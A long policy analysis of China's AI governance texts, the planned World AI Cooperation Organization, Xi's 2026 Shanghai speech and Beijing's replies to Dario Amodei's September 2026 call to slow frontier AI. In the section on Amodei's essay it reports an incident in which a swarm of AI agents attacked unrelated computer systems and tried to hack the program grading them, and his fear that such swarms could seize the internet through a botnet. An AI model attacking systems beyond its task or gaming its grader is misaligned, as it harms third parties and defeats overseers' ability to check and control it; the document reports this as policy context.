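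The Foreign Ministry mentioned neither event when it explained the Initiative on the day of the speech. Its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) linked the Initiative to Xi's earlier "global" initiatives on development, security and civilisation. The spokesperson's summary kept the line about ideology and exclusive groups but left out supply chains, military AI and interference in other countries' affairs. Leaving out supply chains would have been strange if the Initiative were mainly a protest against the chip rules. The American controls probably shaped one important clause, while the main audience was probably the leaders in the hall, most of them from developing countries.

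### The 2025 Action Plan

The second text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came out on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting. The conference, not the State Council, published it, so it ranks below the plans that Chinese ministries and provinces have to carry out. It still had high-level backing, as Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted an English version the same day. The plan's 13 points fall into five groups.

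| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI across the economy | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Apply AI in industry, farming, health care and education; have public services adopt it early; remove barriers to technology |
| Infrastructure and energy | 4, 7 | Build networks, data centres and clean power; agree on standards for computing power and for AI's use of energy and water |
| Shared software and data | 5, 6 | Support open-source communities across borders; explore a global mechanism for sharing data |
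| Standards and safety | 8, 10 | Write standards through existing international bodies; assess risks, test systems and share information about threats |
| Institutions and aid | 11, 12, 13 | Use the UN as the main channel; set up joint laboratories and training for developing countries; hold forums for companies and researchers |

The most striking difference between the two texts is that the 2025 plan has no sentences in which Beijing opposes something, while the 2023 Initiative has several. The plan leaves out the Initiative's references to ideological lines, exclusive groups, coercive measures and military AI. All that remains of the complaint about chips is a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes Beijing's vision in the plan as one that "opposes U.S. hegemony", but the word "hegemony" appears in neither document.

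The plan's mildness bears on whether it was a reply to Washington. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan ("the US plan" below), with "global dominance" as its stated aim. In *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments by Atlantic Council staff, Graham Brookie thought the timing was "no coincidence". Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, allowed that it might be a coincidence.

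The timing supports Mok. The Shanghai conference takes place every summer, and an order that Trump signed in January 2025 gave his officials until 22 July to write the US plan. Chinese officials could anticipate both dates and may have welcomed the contrast. They may have changed some wording at the last moment, but they could not have written and cleared the whole text in three days. If they had wanted to rebut a call for dominance, they would probably have kept the sentences they already had against monopolies.

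### How it compares with the US plan

The US plan is 28 pages long, came with three executive orders, and tells American agencies what to do. China's 2025 Action Plan would fit on two or three pages and is aimed mainly at foreigners. Mok notes that China's strategy for competing at home is in other documents, so anyone who compares only these two will think China is more generous and less competitive than it is.

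The White House wants American companies to export "full-stack" packages, which bundle several AI technologies, with help from bodies such as the US International Development Finance Corporation. According to Just Security, the White House would favour countries that join "America's AI alliance" and match its export controls against US adversaries. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says it would also threaten to penalise allies that did not follow those controls.

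The 2025 Action Plan proposes no such alliance. It barely mentions sales, apart from "supply-demand matchmaking events". Thibaut points out, however, that Huawei already offers governments an "AI in a Box" package, and that Chinese deals of this type often come with financial incentives and training. The plan also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", but it does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and Washington could defend its own chip rules by calling the technology sensitive.

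Neither government acted in line with its plan that summer. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* reports that Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, even though the US plan promised tighter export controls. Beijing, which had objected to those controls for years, discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip because it might contain tracking or remote shutdown features.

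The US and Chinese plans take similar positions on open models. The White House sees "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming global standards and lets developers decide whether to publish their models. The Chinese plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and easier access to technical documentation. Both governments stand to benefit from openness. Just Security explains that Chinese companies are strong in cheaper open-weight models that need less computing power, so openness favours them. The Chinese plan gives slightly more attention to safety, since it includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, while the US plan does not discuss the risks.

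**Standards.** China's 2025 Action Plan supports standards work through three existing organisations, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that has published more than 150 AI standards. Mok sees this as a plan to put states in charge of AI standards, with little or no say for companies and civic groups. The White House complains of Chinese influence in international bodies and of "vague 'codes of conduct'" that it says conflict with American values. It wants American diplomats to use those bodies to "counter authoritarian influence".

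The text does not support his suspicion, though China's long campaign for more state control of the internet gives him grounds for it. The other two organisations are outside the UN, the drafters stress the role of industry, and point 13 is about bringing companies and researchers into governance. China does not control the ITU either. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is an American who defeated a Russian candidate in 2022, and Mok reports that the Trump administration has endorsed her for a second term.

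The US government, which wrote of "dominance", produced more detailed safety proposals than China did. The US plan never uses the term "AI safety", but it names particular dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats, and makes two bodies in the Commerce Department responsible for testing models for them. The Chinese plan calls for a "timely risk assessment" and a "widely recognized safety governance framework", and proposes exploring management by tiers, much as in 2023. Just Security concludes that the American approach is more sophisticated. Part of the gap comes from the type of document, because a government can assign work to its own agencies but not to other countries. Still, the Chinese plan could have proposed a list of dangerous capabilities or a common test, and it contains neither.

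Beijing offers the "Global South", meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets, but it attached no sums of money or dates. Thibaut finds that foreign partners in the US plan are mostly "either potential customers or … obstacles" to bring into line. Her colleague Iria Puyosa thinks developing countries could see the American approach as confrontational. She also warns that Beijing often uses "orderly and free flow of data" to mean keeping data under state control. She adds that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America have criticised their governments for copying Chinese rules.

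### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, on the day the 2025 Action Plan appeared, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China was still preparing the organisation in June 2026.

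Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists ministers and senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. CCTV reported that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November the organisation had 38 founding members. None of the founders named in these reports belongs to the G7, and only China has a leading AI laboratory.

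China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the Standing Committee's published decision. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to do so. The organisation was apparently not yet operating, since Xinhua reported that Guo referred to the "preparatory process" and promised to help turn it into a working body. Xi had said in July that the organisation had "come into being", but this was true only of the agreement.

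The organisation's planned work is modest. Xinhua said in July that members would give priority to helping developing countries build AI skills, matching AI suppliers with buyers and partners, and supporting the UN's existing programmes. Safety is not a separate priority, although the founding agreement's aims include a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction for AI. Xinhua described the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation. Members may work with anyone else, and joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

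This makes membership easy to accept. A government that joined Amodei's coalition would have to support its strategy, and one that wanted the best terms from Washington would have to adopt American export controls. Beijing can do without comparable conditions because it is offering training and commercial contacts rather than a share of a scarce strategic asset.

The organisation is also in some tension with the Initiative. In 2023 Beijing supported talks within the UN about an institution to govern AI, but the body it founded in 2026 is outside the UN system and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials reply that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that the organisation will support the UN's work. They can also cite António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation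 organization* (2026) quotes him as calling the organisation a "natural development" of the Initiative. He was speaking as a guest, however, so his praise is weak evidence of what the UN thinks. In the same speech he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and China would be one of those countries.

Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council had expected something more ambitious. In 2025 she compared the proposal to ICANN, the American-based body that coordinates internet addresses, and thought China might soon create "an ICANN for AI". China and other large developing countries opposed ICANN's role in the 2000s because they feared American control. Ray's comparison overstates the new organisation's power, because every website depends on the system ICANN manages, while nobody will need permission from the Shanghai organisation to train or use a model.

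### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi opened the conference the day after the signing. It was his first time attending in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). His opening speech is the most authoritative recent statement of China's position, and it came ten days before the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism".

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, did not use that word. He began with a friendly reference to the 1956 American workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he criticized the United States indirectly. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that countries should together oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He supported open-source development and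 warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

He also made specific promises, which the earlier texts lacked. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system. The training programme is small. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year.

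Xi's remarks on risk were newer. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and repeated that AI must remain under human control. He said near the end of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to guard against *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known use of the term specifically about AI.

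She did not conclude that Xi shares the Western fear of a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", and noted that leaders used to mention AI safety only in passing or at the end of a speech. Lu thinks Beijing took the safety of the models themselves less seriously while Chinese models were well behind. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether officials now fear the technology more or have learned that a leading AI power should sound concerned.

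Xi's support for both publishing powerful models and keeping AI under control may puzzle American listeners, since a developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, suggested that Chinese officials see AI as a normal technology, like the internet, that a country should spread as widely as possible while managing cybersecurity. If so, they would see no conflict between the two aims, which would explain why the Initiative includes both open-source access and human control without discussing any tension between them.

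ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, was more sceptical of the speech as a whole. He compared it with Xi's 2017 address at Davos, which many foreigners welcomed as a defence of open trade. Within weeks, he said, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile defence system. That precedent is a good reason to judge the promises of 2026 by how China treats governments that displease it. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina raises the harder case of Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Xi said that AI should respect every country's culture, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

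### Convergence and obligation

A main criticism of the Chinese proposals is that Beijing's strategy is much the same as Washington's apart from the diplomatic wording. *The AI Action Plans*, published by Just Security, argues that both governments want to spread AI through their own economies, promote exports and open models, and manage risks without slowing development. Washington came to this position by making safety a lower priority after Trump took office, while Beijing came to it by easing some of its ideological controls on technology companies and slowly beginning to write about the risks of advanced AI. Both also use AI to promote their politics. The White House wants to police "ideological bias" in the models that federal agencies buy, and Chinese regulators check models for agreement with socialist values.

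The argument is convincing about safety and open models but less so as a general claim, because most governments with an AI strategy want more adoption, more exports and manageable risks. The declared US and Chinese policies still differ over whether a country may deny AI to another for political or strategic reasons. Such denial is an explicit aim of the US plan, and Beijing condemned the practice in the Initiative.

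China has narrowed that difference, first with the rare earth controls. Arcesati also cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models. That would mean withholding AI itself and giving up one of the Initiative's clearest promises. For now, the nearest thing to a Chinese reply is the statement in Xi's speech that China provides "international public goods". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the free models as a chance for Beijing to make the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology. Both descriptions can be true, since a developing country may gain from a free model and still come to depend on its maker.

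The other complaint is that the Chinese texts bind no one, which is true of the Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. Their verbs are "support", "encourage" and "explore", and neither has a deadline, a budget or a means of checking compliance.

Chinese officials present the lack of constraints as a merit rather than disputing it. The Initiative's commitment to consensus and a "gradual approach" was deliberate, and Xinhua cited the absence of unnecessary restrictions as a reason to join the new organisation. A poor country with no advanced AI industry might face strict international rules before it has the technology. The lack of constraints also suits China, which has several companies close to the frontier and would have to restrain them under strict rules.

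State media also answer that China acts while others talk. The *Economic Daily*'s *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Action Is What Counts in the Global Governance of AI", 2026) pointed out that China ratified the founding agreement less than four months after the organisation's launch. Ratification meets the complaint in a narrow sense, because China now has a treaty commitment where it previously had only declarations. But the commitment is to an organisation whose sponsors advertise how little it will restrict its members, and ratifying the agreement quickly does not make any AI system safer. The US plan is no stricter, since it gives American agencies tests to run but sets no limit on what American laboratories may build.

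## How has Beijing answered the heads of American AI laboratories?

In September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about an essay by Dario Amodei, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied in one sentence without naming anyone. Over four days around that time, the *Global Times* published much longer and harsher criticism of Amodei. Some Western news reports presented the newspaper's criticism as Beijing's, and one wrongly attributed an attack on the essay to the Commerce Ministry.

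### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He linked to an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

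Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

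The second step would shrink the American lead if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report. He proposed slowing China down too. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to act against smuggling, distillation and the remote use of datacenters outside China.

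Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's belief that these measures, if well executed, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story.

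Amodei had asked for most of these restrictions before. Anthropic wrote in May that America's main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage". The call for a slowdown was new, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. President Trump dismissed it, saying the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The replies of 13 to 16 September

The *Global Times* responded on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. The Chinese text, which the *Beijing Daily* reposted, has a headline about America's "tech right" serving up a Cold War *juben*, or script. Reuters and the Associated Press translated the word as "playbook" and called the piece an editorial. The *Global Times* first compares Amodei's appeal to a campaign against *neijuan* ("involution"), competition so intense that nobody gains from it. It then calls the appeal a disguise for three "containment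 measures": a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on distillation, and protection of American models' weights (their trained parameters) against theft and hacking.

The third item hardly belongs on that list, because a company does not contain anyone by protecting its own files. The *Global Times* also claimed that Amodei wanted to exclude China from the global governance of AI, but this contradicts his third step, which is to try to negotiate with governments such as China's. The newspaper compared his plan to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that leaves China out. Its summary did describe the order of his proposals fairly, saying that the United States would first use restrictions to widen the gap and then seek conditional talks with China on slowing down together.

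The same commentary accepts much of Amodei's premise. It acknowledges that rapid progress in AI has created a danger of *shikong*, the "loss of control" that Xi mentioned in July, and calls this a problem for all humanity. It argues that China is too large and open a supplier of AI to leave out, and that splitting the industry would make loss of control more likely. Amodei also thinks that global pacing cannot work without China, so he and the commentary disagree on this point mainly about what should happen before the talks.

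Just after midnight the *Global Times* published a longer report in English, including interviews with three Chinese experts. Its reporters counted 12 references to China in the essay. People's Daily Online reposted the report that day.

On Monday afternoon, Guo said that the development of AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote open, inclusive AI that benefits everyone, the financial news outlet Yicai reported, citing CCTV. He said that spreading "threat narratives" of all kinds and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

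The Associated Press translated "spreading threat narratives" (散播威胁叙事) as "fearmongering", and the headline of its *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) applied the word to Amodei personally. In Chinese diplomacy, a "threat narrative" is usually one that presents China as the threat, but an English reader could easily conclude from "fearmongering" that the ministry thinks Amodei exaggerates the dangers of AI. Yicai's account supports the usual Chinese meaning, because in it a reporter asked about an American AI company's claim that Chinese AI development threatened the United States. In Xinhua's report, however, the question begins with the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk for a slowdown. The reporter may have raised both subjects, and Guo's "of all kinds" could cover either.

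On 16 September the *Global Times* extended its criticism to both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese trade and telecoms specialists who argued that both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony. As examples of those opposing a slowdown, she cited Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

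Qi's sources are right that both sides of the slowdown debate want an American lead, but their charge of containment is less convincing. Johnson, who opposed a slowdown, proposed to stay ahead by continuing to develop AI, which would hold nobody else back. The charge fits Amodei better. He wanted a slowdown, but he also wants to hold China back, and he has been stricter on chips than the White House.

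One of Qi's experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic's plan left room for this. The only step the company promised to take alone was to admit evaluators, and it did not promise in the essay to develop its models more slowly even if its competitors did not.

### A statement that came before the essay

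On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry replied to the American advisory on distillation, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan wrongly reported in The Next Web, a technology news site, that the ministry was describing Amodei's essay, which appeared three days later. In both Xinhua's Chinese report and its *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the "proof" is the advisory.

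The mistake probably came from the *Global Times* report of 14 September, which Stan cites. The report repeats the ministry's remarks near the end, but says they came "just days before Amodei published his article". The error matters because Stan's article then says the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post like White House policy, which no Commerce Ministry statement on the essay supports. The "Cold War script" in her headline, which she attributes to Beijing, was also the *Global Times*'s phrase.

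### The ministry's tone and the tabloid's

The *Global Times* accused Amodei by name of serving Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and called his plan "hypocritical and short-sighted". Guo did not mention the United States, chips, hegemony or any company. The claims about Amodei's motives all came from the newspaper and the people it interviewed, so they are weak evidence that Chinese officials think he is only pretending to fear AI.

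The Foreign Ministry can be sharper than Guo was that Monday. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in his April reply on distillation, he urged Washington to "abandon its bias". Earlier in September, the ministry also answered a question about an Anthropic report on alleged China-linked activities. The *Global Times* ran that reply under a headline, listed beside Qi's article, that China "firmly opposes distortion of facts and smears". The tone may differ because Anthropic had accused China of particular misdeeds, whereas Amodei's essay was mostly a proposal.

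On 9 September, hours before the Commerce Ministry's angry statement on distillation, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning about the same American accusations. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she said she had not read the specific reports, hoped Washington would avoid "unfounded accusations", and thought the two countries should strengthen cooperation. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, which gave diplomats a reason to avoid a quarrel. The Commerce Ministry was defending Chinese companies against possible sanctions, so it had more reason to be combative.

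Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, had already gone further than Guo would. On 30 August it accused Anthropic of bad behavior, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also wrote that before any "substantive" AI talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Bloomberg says the account often signals official thinking, which makes the post more informative than an ordinary newspaper commentary, though the government can still disown it.

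Amodei's first step partly met the demand for audits, since outside evaluators would check Anthropic's safety practices from inside the company. He also called on governments to require the same of other leading developers. The *Global Times* commentary of 13 September does not mention this. A Chinese negotiator could fairly answer that one company's promise is not a law, but it was the proposal in the essay closest to what the CCTV account had asked for two weeks earlier.

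### Is the motive commercial?

Two of the experts the *Global Times* interviewed for its 14 September report thought Amodei was protecting his business. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, said Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers. In her view, Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

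Liu Shaoshan, who used to work with Amodei, directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen. He argued that technology companies gain by making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security or the future of civilization, he said, they see its makers as "strategic infrastructure" rather than ordinary companies. That gives the companies more political weight, makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry, and raises their valuations.

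Some Americans share this suspicion. The *Global Times* quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. It also cited the Associated Press, which reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings that could value them at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The critics can quote Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was presumably reassuring companies and officials who feared losing too much from a slowdown, but he did present protecting commercial advantage as a merit of the plan. If all the leading American companies slowed down together while Washington held back the Chinese ones, Anthropic would lose little ground to its competitors.

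The dates fit Xiao's explanation less well. Amodei (2025) called for "strong export controls" in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January that year, and he had proposed blocking adversaries' access to chips in October 2024. Both came before DeepSeek released R1 and long before the Chinese models of 2026 that Xiao had in mind. Competition from Chinese models may have made him more insistent, especially about distillation, but it cannot explain why he first took that position.

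Anthropic has also turned away customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, said that in September 2025 it had barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. He said no other leading AI company had done this. The ban cost Anthropic sales, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude, so Xiao could cite it as well.

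Amodei disputes the charge that he wants to stop open-source AI. In July he said he objected to selling chips to China, not to open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). This does not fully answer Xiao, because Anthropic also objected to Chinese open-weight models in its May paper.

Liu explains why a company might exaggerate, but he does not show that Amodei did. The main incident in the essay happened at a competitor, and Amodei could cite METR's investigation of it. His botnet forecast is much more open to Liu's criticism, since he presented it only as his own worry. Liu himself warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Chinese commentators also have commercial interests in mind. Chinese AI companies would benefit from freer access to chips, and the *Global Times* used the same report to advertise more than 10 billion downloads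 of China's open-source models.

### Safety and advantage in one argument

Liu also complained that Amodei had put AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests "into the same framework". Yuyuantantian had similarly asked in August for a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

This describes the essay accurately. Amodei supports pacing because AI systems might escape control, and he supports the chip restrictions partly because he believes a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". AI could escape control whichever country was ahead, but a Chinese official who shares that fear has no reason to accept that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. By putting both arguments in one plan, Amodei made it harder for Beijing to agree with him about the risk of losing control.

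He could reply that the two are connected, because a government that uses powerful AI to dominate others also endangers people's safety. Some American critics doubt that he has shown this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how far ahead China would have to be, in which capabilities and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

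In China, too, part of the argument for AI safety comes from people whose job is national security. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, ABC News reported. Yuyuantantian wanted all the participants to draw the line between threats and competition jointly. The difficulty with this remedy is that it would give Beijing a veto over what Washington may treat as a threat.

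### What would cooperation under chip restrictions look like?

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself. Amodei accepts that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide will eventually require cooperation with China, yet he openly seeks a wider American lead and wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models.

This is logically consistent, since a government can pressure a rival first and bargain with it later. In an interview with ChinaTalk after his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei also argued that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. On this view, a lead gives the United States room to be careful. Some of his Western critics make the opposite complaint to Xiang's. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that winning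 is what counts.

Xiang's objection is stronger as a criticism of the plan's timing and incentives. Amodei feared a destructive swarm within six to twelve months, but expected the American lead to widen over three to five years. If Washington waited for that lead, talks could begin years after the danger arrived. Amodei can answer that talks could start immediately, but Washington would then be asking for China's help while announcing that it meant to leave China further behind.

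If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the computing power needed to build it, Lizzi Lee asked in the Associated Press story, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, also said that each country wants to make sure the other can't establish a technological chokepoint over it.

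Beijing's interest in an agreement would depend on its terms. If both governments accepted the same limit on how fast their models could improve, the American lead would stay roughly where it was, and China would give up its chance to catch up. If they agreed instead that nobody could pass a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, Chinese companies could catch up to that level. Beijing would find this much more attractive, but the chip restrictions would delay Chinese companies in reaching that level, as Amodei wants.

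Exchanging information would be easier. Laboratories could report incidents like the one at OpenAI, or share methods for testing whether a model is safe, without needing many chips or changing which country leads. A government that is behind has little to lose from this and may learn something. But sharing information would not slow anyone down, so it would fall well short of the global pacing that Amodei proposed.

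A limit on development would also require inspections. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and an agreement with China would presumably need something similar inside Chinese laboratories. Beijing would have to admit inspectors to companies that American intelligence agencies had just accused of copying American models, and would probably suspect some of the inspectors of spying. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors at Anthropic or OpenAI, particularly since Amodei also asks in his plan for better protection against the theft of model weights.

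## How do Chinese scholars explain the American pursuit of superiority?

Chinese scholars who study American AI policy nearly all think that Washington is determined to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about why. Some blame Silicon Valley investors who profit from the rivalry. Others attribute it to something like a religious faith in superintelligence, or to the usual behaviour of a great power protecting its lead. They also give Beijing conflicting advice. Several want talks on AI risk, while two whose work Western newsletters have translated want China to build a position much like the one it accuses the United States of seeking.

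### Silicon Valley's right wing

Days after the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese strategists were urging Beijing to study the ideas of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other right-wing American technology investors. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who a year later accused Amodei of protecting his business, discussed the same subject that September.

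Xiao (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, traced the plan to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who want free markets, light regulation and an end to what they call "woke culture". David Sacks, the investor who led Trump's AI policy, was central to drafting it. Thiel, a founder of the military data company Palantir, had promoted the use of AI in war, and Musk advised the president informally. Xiao also saw the movement's ideals in the plan, above all "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should not need approval to try something.

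She writes that the Biden administration also wanted to keep the American lead. Her argument about the tech right therefore explains Trump's methods, such as steering federal money away from states that regulate AI heavily, but not his goal.

Zhang Monan, of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a state-backed think tank in Beijing, goes much further in *Rise of “Silicon Valley Right” Reshaping Tech Landscape* (2026). She describes a "tech-political complex" in which technology investors helped pay for Trump's victory and then gained control of federal power. She says they treat their companies' commercial interests as the national interest and want the armed forces to adopt their products. She cites $800 million in Pentagon contracts for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI as an example. She also calls the Silicon Valley right the staunchest supporter of the technology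 blockade against China.

The timing counts against her explanation. Washington issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, under Biden, when by her own account Silicon Valley was still a Democratic stronghold. American technology companies also have different commercial interests in chip exports. Nvidia earns money by selling chips such as the H20 to China, while Anthropic, which wanted the H20 banned, may gain if nobody sells such chips there.

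The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a magazine of ideas, also see profit as the main motive. In a 2025 commentary on DeepSeek, which Lu summarised for the newsletter ChinAI in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, they argue that right-wing capital in Silicon Valley plays up the rivalry with China to make itself look important, and has used it to obtain export controls abroad and deregulation at home. They say DeepSeek showed that a company with modest resources could match the monopolies. By publishing its models, DeepSeek also let schools, hospitals and factories run AI cheaply on their own machines. The editors credit the socialist system behind DeepSeek with offering a form of AI "compatible with society".

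The scholars' best evidence is OpenAI's lobbying. In March 2025 the company promoted "democratic AI" to the US government and asked for a ban on "authoritarian AI" from China, which would have removed a competitor. The scholars' contrast between capital and socialism is much weaker. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its chips, and the stock of about 50,000 that Amodei cited was large. Openness isn't especially socialist either, since Meta had published some of the most widely used open-weight models before DeepSeek became famous.

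### A faith in the singularity

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who has frequent contact with several ministries, attributes the American pursuit of superiority to conviction as well as greed. His essay *China's AI Strategy*, published in Chinese in September 2025, compares American AI research to the Daoist search for immortality. He writes that Americans expect a general-purpose model to have a sudden moment of enlightenment, surpass human experts in every field and then speed up its own evolution, a point many call the singularity. In this view, the country that got there first could crush its rival as an advanced civilisation crushes a primitive one. Americans therefore fear that China will get there first, and hope to settle the whole contest by getting there before China does.

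This is a caricature of views that Aschenbrenner and Amodei do hold. Both expect AI to accelerate its own improvement, and both fear that whoever leads when that happens may be impossible to catch. But "faith" is a poor word for their reasoning. Amodei bases his forecast on how performance rises with spending, which other people can check.

Di doubts that AI will ever reach the singularity, though he thinks it may keep approaching it forever. He calls the dream of superintelligence a placebo for an American industry under pressure from Chinese competitors. He expected the boom to become hysterical and then collapse between 2026 and 2030, and advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese cash. He cited, among other evidence, companies that had found AI slower than their own programmers at writing code. This evidence is now outdated, since by September 2026 Amodei was writing that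 AI systems had sharply accelerated the development of their successors.

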